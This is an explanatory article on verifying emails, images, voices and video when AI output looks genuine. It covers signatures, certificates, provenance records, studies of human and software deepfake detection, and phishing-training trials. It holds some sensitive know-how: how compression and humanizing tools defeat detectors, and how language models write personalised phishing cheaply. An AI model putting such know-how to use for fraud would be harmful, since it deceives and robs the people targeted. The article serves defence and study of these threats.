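# From human judgement to protocols: how to verify messages and media when AI output looks genuine

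## What it means to check the source instead of the content

Authentication is proof that a message or file came from the holder of a particular key, internet domain, telephone number or device. Content inspection is different because a person or program judges whether something is genuine from the words, pixels or sound alone. For most of the internet's history, people relied on inspection, spotting fraudulent emails by their bad spelling and doctored photographs by their odd shadows. Generative AI now produces text, voices and pictures without those flaws, and email providers, telephone companies, browser makers, camera makers and legislators have worked increasingly to have machines check the source.

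An email fraud from August 2026 shows the difference. Over three days, attackers sent more than a million emails, most of them to people in the United States, under the names of chief executives, finance chiefs and presidents of the recipients' own companies. Microsoft (2026) detected the campaign and analysed the messages. Suppose a clerk in accounts payable receives one in the finance chief's name. It is a short note approving the invoice below, for a bank transfer of nearly $50,000. The invoice is itemised, carries the branding of the software company ServiceNow, and names the clerk's company and the finance chief in the billing box. The attackers invented the note, the invoice and the forwarded exchange beneath it, in which the finance chief and ServiceNow's president discuss the purchase.

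The clerk can check whether the email looks right, and these emails did contain errors. Some subject lines misspelt "payment", and the forwarded messages lacked the headers that real forwarding adds. In the thread, the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice directly to the accounts staff without copying him, but the invoice then came from him. A more careful forger, or a better model, would avoid these mistakes.

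The clerk can instead check whether the email came from its claimed sender. Better writing would not have changed the evidence in this case. The emails displayed the executive's name but came from other addresses, including some under Japanese, Portuguese and British country codes. Replies went to a domain that the attackers had registered on 31 July, three days before the first emails.

A clerk who asks the second question also doesn't need to settle whether a machine wrote the text, because a fake invoice typed by a person costs the same $50,000. Microsoft found signs of AI in the emails' code, such as long explanatory comments and very uniform templates, but said that these could not establish how much of the content AI had generated.

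Police call this type of fraud business email compromise. It cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints. It can also fool people who are suspicious. In early 2024 an employee of the design and engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message asking for a secret transaction and suspected phishing, according to police cited by KTVZ. He doubted the source but responded by examining more content, a video call on which the finance chief and other colleagues looked and sounded like themselves. They were deepfakes, and he sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reported that he learned of the fraud when he later checked with the company.

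### Who does the work

The verification burden is the work of deciding whether a message or file is genuine, plus the loss if that decision is wrong. These can fall on different people. In the invoice case, the clerk does the work and the company loses the money. AI has increased the work because fakes are now easy to make, while checking still takes time. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), which surveyed experts on AI disinformation, describes this as a gap between the effort of generating and verifying, and argues for tools that show where something came from instead of machines that determine truth. There are four competing strategies for dealing with the burden, and each shifts the work to someone else.

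When an employer or a school trains people to spot fakes, it teaches them which signs to look for, and they then inspect every message themselves. Much of the public has to do the same without the training. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) observes that newsrooms and broadcasters once vouched for what they published, and that audiences now have to judge the credibility of all sorts of sources themselves. *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends* (Cooke, 2025) argues that relying mainly on human perception is no longer feasible.

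Cryptographic authentication moves the work of checking a message from its reader to the sender and the receiving system. The sender sets up keys and signs outgoing messages. The signatures are then checked by a verifier, which can be software, such as a browser, or an organisation, such as a mailbox provider. If the verifier also applies enforcement, meaning it blocks or sets aside messages that fail, the reader never sees the forged message. If it only records the failure, the reader is no better off than before.

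Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. The camera or image generator that makes the file writes and signs the record, and every editing program, archive and publishing system that later handles the file must keep the record and add to it. If one tool drops the record, the earlier tools' work is lost. Some makers therefore add a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself, which is meant to survive when the record does not.

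With filtering and labelling, the platform does the checking. Its software examines uploads and blocks them, shows them to fewer people, or attaches a label, a visible notice that AI made or changed the content. The software may check the source by reading signatures and watermarks, or it may inspect the content itself. The platform seldom bears the loss when it misses a fake, so it has less reason to check well. Schellmann and colleagues find that platforms earn money from attention whether or not the content is genuine, and mostly act when advertisers or regulators press them.

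*Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, recommends that organisations combine provenance with education, policy and detection.

### How a signature works

Cryptographic authentication and signed provenance use the same few tools. The first is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, requires that it be infeasible to find either an input that produces a given digest or two different inputs that produce the same digest. With the widely used SHA-256, the digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25.

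A digest alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new digest to match. Digital signatures address this with two mathematically linked numbers called a key pair. The owner keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. The signature is a code that the owner makes from the digest with the private key. Anyone can check it with the public key, and the check fails if the signed data has changed.

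This example uses toy numbers to show the steps of RSA, one of the methods in the standard. The finance chief's public key is (33, 3) and the private key is (33, 7). To hash a message, we count A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26, take digits at face value, add everything up, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The finance chief writes PAY 500. The sum is 16 + 1 + 25 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 47, so the digest is 14.
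2. To sign, the finance chief's software raises 14 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 20. It sends the message with 20 attached.
3. The clerk's software raises 20 to the power 3, which gives 8,000, and divides by 33. The remainder is 14. It also hashes the message it received and gets 14. The two match, and the signature is valid.
4. Now someone on the way changes the 5 to a 9. PAY 900 adds up to 51, with a digest of 18. The signature still yields 14, so the check fails.

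To make the altered message pass, the forger needs a signature that yields 18, and computing one requires the private exponent, 7. That exponent is easy to find here because 33 is small enough to factor easily into 3 × 11. The factors give 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which ordinary computers cannot factor in any useful time. A large quantum computer could, and NIST does not expect the algorithms in this standard to withstand one.

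A worse flaw in the toy hash is that PAY 5000 also adds up to 47, so a thief could add a zero and the signature would still pass. The standard therefore requires that nobody be able to find two inputs with the same digest.

### Whose key is it?

The clerk's software checked the message against the finance chief's public key, but this check doesn't show who signed the message unless something ties the key to the finance chief. A forger can easily generate a key pair, sign the request with the private key and claim that the public key is the finance chief's. NIST gives the example of someone who signs a message with a valid key pair and claims that the President of the United States signed it.

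A public key is usually tied to a named party by a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted body called a certification authority, or certificate authority. The authority asks the applicant for proof of identity, puts the applicant's name and public key into one document, and signs it with its own private key. It should also make the applicant prove they hold the matching private key. Otherwise, NIST warns, a dishonest applicant could have their own name attached to somebody else's public key and then claim to be the source of that person's messages.

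The certificate is also signed, so the verifier needs the authority's public key and must again check whose key it is. This checking has to stop somewhere, and in practice it stops at a trust list, a set of authorities or signers that the verifier has decided in advance to accept. Browsers and operating systems come with such lists, and most users never see them. Whoever keeps the list decides which signatures count, and mathematics does not help with that decision. Because the lists go out of date, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of signed media, calls for updating them regularly as security incidents come to light.

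Keys can leak, and a signature made with a stolen key is indistinguishable from the owner's. When a key is no longer safe to trust, the authority can revoke its certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Verifiers have to check for revocation, either in a published list or by asking the authority directly. A verifier that skips this check will keep accepting the thief's signatures until the certificate expires. Revocation is harder to handle for photographs, because people look at them for years. If a camera's certificate is revoked in June, a picture from March may still be genuine, but the verifier can only tell if it has trustworthy evidence of when the picture was signed.

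### Unaltered, from this key, from this party, true

A tick or padlock on a screen can stand for any of four claims: integrity (the data is unaltered), origin (it came from this key), identity (the key belongs to this party) and truth (the content is accurate). Each needs its own evidence, and each can hold while the next one fails.

The mathematical check of a digital signature covers integrity and origin. Integrity means that the data has not changed since it was signed, but the check cannot show what happened to the data before then. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance combines origin with identity. The calculation shows only that a holder of the private key signed the data, and the name comes from the certificate.

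A reader can mistake one name for another and misidentify a message's source even when every check passes. The August attackers registered a domain that resembled ServiceNow's. A person who controls such a domain can obtain keys and a certificate for it, and the certificate will be accurate because it ties the key to the lookalike domain, which does belong to that person.

Checking the source does not catch a thief who is using a stolen account. Dulovic (2026), in *When a client's mailbox is sending fake invoices*, writes for accountants when a thief is using a client's real mailbox to bill vendors and customers. Such an invoice comes from the right domain and account, so it passes a check of the source. Proving that a key or account belongs to the named person therefore doesn't prove that they meant to send the message.

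A signature does not prove that the content is true. According to Young and colleagues, even when a provenance record is valid, belief in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator can establish that the photograph is real, but that does not show that the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Reporters had to consult weapons experts to determine whether it did.

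The signed record can itself be false. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-generated images with signed records that attributed them to a human author. The records were valid under C2PA, the main industry standard for signed provenance, even though a watermark in the same pixels identified the images as AI-generated. Each check passed when run alone. Their remedy, an audit that compares both signals, classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The audit can detect a false record only when the watermark contradicts it, so it would miss one on an image without a watermark.

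Knowing whether a person or an AI made something also does not show whether it is accurate. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical content, makes this point about health advice, which can be right despite an AI label or wrong despite a human author.

A signature gives the recipient someone to hold responsible. The recipient can show a third party that the signatory signed, and the signatory cannot easily deny it later, which NIST calls non-repudiation. A clerk who receives a properly signed request from the finance chief to pay an invoice still does not know whether the company owes the money, but can prove that the finance chief is responsible for that judgement.

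### When there is no signature

Most messages and files carry no signature that a verifier can use, so someone has to decide how to treat them. *Breaking the Wheel, Credibility, and Hermeneutical Injustice* (Matthews, 2024), a reply to the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris, discusses a "reactive" approach to synthetic media, which tries to detect fakes, and a "proactive" one, which tries to prove what is genuine. The proactive approach tends to shift the burden of proof to the people who publish, including those who cannot sign or have good reason not to. The NSA advises that a missing record should not automatically make a file less trustworthy, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the technology. It also expects that wide adoption of such records may lead the public to suspect unsigned media anyway.

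How suspicious a verifier should be of an unsigned item depends on coverage, the share of genuine items that arrive with a valid signature. Suppose a company receives 1,000 genuine payment requests and 10 forged ones in a year, and no forger can obtain a valid signature. At 60% coverage, a rule that sets aside every unsigned request stops all 10 forgeries but also holds up 400 genuine requests. Staff would soon learn to release requests without checking them. At 99% coverage, the same rule sets aside the 10 forgeries and only 10 genuine requests.

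Coverage like that isn't achievable across the whole internet. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) concludes that provenance can raise confidence in signed items but cannot label all the rest. It recommends starting where genuineness matters most, such as in official announcements, election information, evidence and financial authorisation. Payment requests suit this approach well, because a company can require its own executives to sign them, and a clerk can check 20 doubtful ones a year by telephone.

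## How well people and software can still recognise AI output

When an item arrives without a usable signature, people and platforms mostly fall back on inspecting its content. They can mistake a fake for genuine or something genuine for a fake, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. On a test where half the items are fake, a person who calls everything real scores 50%, as does one who calls everything fake.

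### Video

In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested how well people recognise fake videos of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, a format that suits impostors. They collected 271 real clips and had seven recent video models generate counterparts from either a text description of the scene or the real clip's first frame. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections, which consist largely of face swaps and manipulated talking heads, so the drop comes from the new generators, not careless viewing.

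Viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but fewer than half of those from Google's Veo 3.1. Clips from LTX 2.3, an open-source model from Lightricks, were the hardest to detect. When LTX worked from a real first frame, viewers called 25.2% of its clips fake, about the same as the 24.0% of real clips they called fake. Similar rates would be expected if the generated clips had no visible flaws.

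Everyday scenes seem a little easier to judge. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults silent clips of scenes such as cats playing and people cooking, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank among other people by nearly 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in individual judgements were also more willing to share the clips.

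The clues also go out of date. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers recognised 79% of clips that an earlier Lightricks model had animated from still pictures, but only 43% of clips that Veo 3 had made from text. In *DF26*, by contrast, Lightricks' fakes were harder to recognise when they started from a real picture. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different subjects, but a viewer who had learned to spot the flaws in animated stills in 2025 would have had little use for that skill a year later. Sarfraz's viewers also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

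Expertise may not help much either. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips, compressed as they would be on social media, were fake. The specialists did no better than the students, and participants overall were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake.

### Voices

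Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a public online game in which 1,768 people judged recordings as real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of them, about the same as in a smaller version of the game in 2021, but they had become more suspicious of real speech, and their accuracy on it fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The figure for fakes held steady partly because some came from old systems. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for a fraudster to use.

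Judging whether a voice on the phone belongs to a relative is a different task from judging whether it is AI-generated. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that listeners matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI about 60% of the time. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time, compared with 26% for real recordings of two different people.

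Voice clones are easier to detect when listeners can compare them with a real recording. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners heard two recordings of meeting speech and had to pick the real one. They chose the clone in 27% to 36% of rounds for the best of five cloning systems, whereas a perfect clone would be chosen half the time. Listeners noticed that the clones lacked background sounds and natural changes of pace and emotion. The victim of a telephone fraud usually hears one voice with nothing to compare it to, and the line hides much of the background. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners scored below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls.

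### Pictures and text

Two studies found very different accuracy in recognising AI-generated pictures. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people judged 85.2% of portraits correctly. The AI portraits were made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year among people using phones. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found 54% accuracy among 165 people, but it deliberately used difficult Midjourney images. A forger can also pick the best of many attempts, so Pavão's figure is probably the better guide to deliberate deception, and Kim and Kim's is probably the better guide to pictures people see while scrolling. Neither study covers image models released in 2026.

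Most readers do little better than chance at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several studies in which readers could not tell AI text from human text, including one with licensed psychologists and psychotherapists. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. People don't seem to recognise AI reliably in conversation either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who talked with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for five minutes took its writing for a human's 77% of the time.

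### The older studies

People were already poor at detecting the output of earlier generators. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%. The 95% confidence interval, 48.9% to 62.1%, is compatible with guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and the confidence interval for each also included 50%. Müller and Choong note that *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), which tested 1,276 people, also found detection near chance.

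Diel and colleagues found that accuracy rose to 65.1% in studies that gave people feedback, support from AI, or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws, but people still misjudged about one item in three. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies and called the results of such interventions mixed.

### People against software

Software does not always do better. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) took up this question in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* after a US judge asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. They swapped two volunteers' faces into a real video he had sent, in which the camera moved and zoomed and the face was often small or partly hidden. Detection software could not classify the fakes correctly.

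The researchers then compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. On a standard collection drawn from YouTube, people averaged 74.3% accuracy and the detectors 61.0%. The second set combined videos that volunteers had recorded at home while doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet with fakes of those videos. People scored 78.4% on it and the detectors 53.7%.

This is good evidence that people can beat software at spotting face swaps in ordinary home video. The home-video fakes were all face swaps, which leave the room and most of the body real, so the finding doesn't carry over to fully generated video. Shykula's volunteers did about as well on older fakes but scored 52.6% on the new ones.

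People and detectors made different errors. The researchers combined the ratings for each video, about six of them from people, and gave more weight to the more accurate judges. The combined human verdict was right 89.0% of the time on the YouTube set and 92.8% on the home videos. Adding the detectors raised accuracy on the YouTube set to 94.1% and left it about the same on the home videos, at 92.4%, but it eliminated the confident errors on both sets. People's confident errors were mostly fakes they took for real (22 of 27), while all eight of the detectors' were real videos they flagged as fake. No video caused a confident error in both groups, although with so few cases this could be luck.

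Shykula and colleagues offer some support for the idea that people and software use different traces. The LTX clips that viewers could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify.

### Detectors on media in the wild

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of fakes a detector catches against the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

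Detectors score high on familiar test collections. One detector in *DF26* had an AUROC of 0.943 on an older collection but 0.498 on the new clips, where the best of the nine tested reached 0.697. Old training data explains part of the drop. Retraining the best detector on clips from one open-source generator raised its AUROC on Veo 3.1 from 0.766 to 0.956. Retraining it on clips from another generator lowered its average score, so it is hard to know in advance which fakes a detector should be trained on.

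Reposting makes fake videos even harder for software to detect, because platforms compress uploaded videos and compression destroys the faint traces that many detectors look for. Liu and colleagues put 10,000 videos through up to 20 rounds of simulated reposting, using settings measured on WhatsApp, TikTok and four other services. They tested 18 detectors, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of the real videos, and the best caught 14.1% of the fakes. That detector's AUROC fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5 within five rounds of compression.

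*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on fabricated footage of crises. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on which group of generators made them. Flagging 5% of videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes.

Both of those studies built their own fakes, whereas *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected fakes that people had shared on social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUROC on this collection and that no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. Commercial products may have improved since, but their advertised scores are open to doubt, partly because a detector can do well on a test collection by learning an irrelevant difference between the real and generated videos, such as frame rate.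 *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

Müller and Choong's own voice detector was right 94.5% of the time, more than 20 percentage points ahead of the players. They tested it on published speech collections, not telephone calls. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

Text is the exception. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author works at Pangram, but the general-purpose models performed just as well. Their ability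 is new, as GPT-4o scored only 55% on a similar task in 2024.

These documents averaged about 750 words, and some older kinds of detector do worse on shorter texts. In tests reported in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), one detector wrongly flagged 61% of human texts that were 50 words long. Another caught 32% of AI texts at that length, compared with 72% of longer ones, while a third was equally good at every length. Mixed authorship also makes detection harder. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of texts that were entirely AI, but 81% of those in which a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors flagged many human abstracts after light AI editing, yet missed nearly all AI rewrites that had been put through a tool designed to make them sound human.

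### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can exceed a certain AUROC. The limit depends on how much AI output differs from human output, which they measure by the total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible outputs, between the probability that the AI's output falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same thing.

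Suppose a company's staff begin their emails with "Hi" 50% of the time, "Hello" 30% and "Dear" 20%, while its chatbot uses "Hi" 40% of the time, "Hello" 30% and "Dear" 30%. For any set of these greetings, the staff's and chatbot's frequencies differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. A detector that flags every "Dear" catches 30% of the chatbot's emails and wrongly flags 20% of the staff's.

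The outputs that a detector flags are themselves a set, so the share of AI items it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. On the graph of catches against false alarms, the curve must therefore stay below a line that starts at TV and rises until it reaches 1. The space above that line is a triangle whose two short sides measure 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from the whole square leaves 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same as

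AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. With TV at 0.02, it is 0.5 + 0.02 − 0.0002, or about 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. The best possible detector for the greetings scores 0.565, slightly below its limit. TV must be much higher when false alarms have to be rare. A detector can catch 90% of AI items while flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

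Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models became better at imitating people, and their measurements on GPT-2 and small test models suggested the same. Their theorem is sound, but this prediction has not held for ordinary AI prose, which is fluent but still recognisable. If Gemini catches 97% of AI documents and flags 0.01% of human ones, the total variation distance between the AI and human texts in those collections must be about 0.97 or more. Deliberately rewriting AI text to look human can still lower this distance.

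A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, either. The compressed videos may still contain differences that no current detector looks for.

### Many samples from one source

The limit applies to a single item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has more than one, such as the posts on a Twitter account, which may number in the hundreds. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of their output approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

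We can learn very little from the greeting in one email. But in 400 emails, the staff would use "Dear" about 80 times and the chatbot about 120 times. If we attribute a batch of 400 to the chatbot whenever "Dear" appears more than 100 times, we correctly identify about 98% of the chatbot's batches and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the staff's.

The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if TV falls from 0.1 to 0.02, a detector needs about 25 times as many. The calculation assumes the samples are independent and come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent samples, but an account whose owner writes half the posts and generates the rest is a harder case. The reply helps a platform looking for automated accounts but does little for a teacher with one essay or a clerk with one invoice.

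### When fakes are rare

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false if few of the items it checks are fake. For example, if 100 of 10,000 items (1%) are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine items catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 genuine items. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. Among 100 fakes and 9,900 real videos, the best detector in Liu's test, set to flag 1% of real videos, would catch about 14 fakes and raise 99 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight would be correct. With the same mix of texts, Gemini's results would give 97 correct alarms and one false one. But Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, and at that rate about a third of its alarms would be false. Some of those articles may have been AI-written,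 which nobody could check. A platform that screens every upload handles many genuine items, so it would need a very low false-alarm rate before it could block content based on a detector alone.

### What is still recognisable

Ordinary viewers can no longer distinguish the best image-to-video model's short silent clips of a person talking from real footage. They still recognise clips from some other current models as fake about three times in four. Software can often recognise generated video if it was trained on similar fakes and gets a clean copy, but current detectors are unreliable once the video has been reposted a few times.

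A good voice clone is hard to recognise over the telephone, though people can usually pick it out when they hear it alongside a real recording. Most people could spot ordinary AI portraits from mid-2025, but they could not spot carefully selected ones.

Readers can seldom recognise AI text. The best software can identify it reliably if it is several hundred words long and nobody has disguised it, but is much less reliable on short messages. The note sent in the finance chief's name in August 2026 was short, and the clerk had only one such exchange to judge.

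## Training people to spot fakes: the phishing trials

Many employers train their staff to spot fraudulent email. The best evidence on whether this works comes from phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick people into clicking a link, opening an attachment or giving away a password. Employers can test the training by sending staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and counting the clicks.

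Some training teaches people to inspect messages for signs such as misspellings, odd links and false urgency. Other training teaches a procedure, such as reporting doubtful emails to the security team or confirming a payment by calling a known number. A procedure can protect employees even when they cannot tell whether a message is genuine. Most of the trials tested inspection training.

### The San Diego trial

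In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its employees one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for 19,789 employees. The ten different emails, or lures, had subjects such as a traffic ticket or a shared document.

The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked a phishing link saw an error page. In the other four groups, a click led straight to a training page, a method known as embedded training. Two of these groups got a static page of advice, and two got an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one group saw generic material and the other saw the email they had just fallen for, with its warning signs pointed out.

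Across the ten lures, an average of just under 14% of untrained employees clicked, compared with about 12% of trained ones. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but would stop few attacks. If an attacker sent an average lure to 20 employees and needed only one click, the attack would succeed about 95% of the time against untrained staff and 92% against trained staff.

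The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. An email about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, and one about the vacation policy drew 30.8%. People who resisted one lure often clicked on a later one. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

The training had only a small effect partly because it reached few people, and only briefly. Employees saw it only if they clicked, which about one in ten did in a typical campaign. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. They were no less likely to complete a repeat session than a first one, so fatigue does not explain the lack of interest.

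The medical centre also required everyone to take an annual security course. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to retake it.

Interactive exercises may have helped the employees who completed them. These employees had 19% lower odds of clicking on later lures than those who received exercises but never completed one. They may already have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who completed a static page showed no such gain. But employees had to answer every question to complete an exercise, and only had to click a button at the end to complete a static page, so the exercises may have selected more strongly for diligence. To settle this, a trial would have to get a random group of employees to finish the exercise.

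### Two other large trials

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees more likely to click on simulated phishing emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the 15-month trial, run at a large company whose businesses included logistics, finance and transport. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, half of whom saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, and the other half clicked 3,087 times.

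The page may have given some employees a false sense of security. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. The trial also tested only voluntary training.

The same trial tested warnings placed above the suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% fewer. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not work significantly better. The warnings appeared only on simulated phishing emails. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, and staff might learn to ignore its warnings.

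*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial of mandatory training at a US financial technology firm. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until the trial ended. Each of the 12,511 participants then received one simulated phishing email.

The researchers graded the emails with the NIST Phish Scale, which rates a lure as harder to detect when it contains fewer warning signs and its story fits the recipient's work more closely. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy lures to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

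Training had no significant effect on clicks (p = 0.450) or on reporting (p = 0.417). Trained employees clicked slightly more often than untrained ones, at 10.5% against 9.8%, but if training made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 45% of the time. The control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most staff to complete their annual training. A rough calculation from these figures gives a range from 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, so the result is compatible with the small benefit in San Diego. Training may have helped against hard lures and done harm with easy ones, but the evidence for this is weak because the comparison divides the small control group further.

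Rozema and Davis's earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), covered about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, apparently an early part of the same trial. It stated that interactive training had increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group. In the full data, 9.9% of the interactive group reported the email and 8.9% of the control group did, a relative gain of only 11%.

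The researchers do not explain the change, but it probably happened because the control group was small. If that group made up the same share of the early sample as of the full one, it had about 150 people. If 11 of them (7.3%) and 10% of the interactive group reported the email, the gain would be about 37%, and four more reports from the control group would erase it. The poster shows no significance test.

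### Why some studies find a benefit

Most earlier studies of embedded training reported that it worked. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers gave the material their attention. In one that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on training, far longer than most employees in San Diego did.

Some studies in real workplaces also found that staff clicked less over time, but these studies had no untrained group for comparison, so the drop may not have come from training. In the San Diego trial, the control group clicked on 31.0% of the vacation emails but only 9.0% of those about enrolling for benefits. If an employer had sent the vacation email in January and the benefits email in June, its click rate would have fallen by more than two thirds without any training.

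Training can also help by serving as a reminder rather than by teaching. Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain's team in which embedded training led to small improvements, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. This suggests an occasional reminder may achieve much of what a course does, at lower cost.

### What AI changes

Spear phishing, which targets a particular person, used to take time because the attacker had to research each victim. Language models can now do the research and write the email. The largest experiment so far is Czybik, Kouam and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 7,741 employees of a German university. Starting from an email address, the researchers' software searched the web, built a profile of the person and wrote a tailored message,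 such as a conference invitation. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents.

Recipients clicked on 10.4% of the personalised emails that arrived. The paper's figure of 10.0% includes undelivered emails. They clicked on 3.7% of generic emails written by AI and 4.1% of generic emails written by people. A researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending about seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of recipients clicked.

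Among people with public information online, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Across all recipients the increase was nearly threefold, but the groups were not alike. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. Among the few hundred recipients of generic emails who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the AI-written message and 5% on the human-written one.

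A real attack might get higher click rates than the study did. The researchers used only simple models that they could run locally, and the staff had received training and knew a test was coming, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study.

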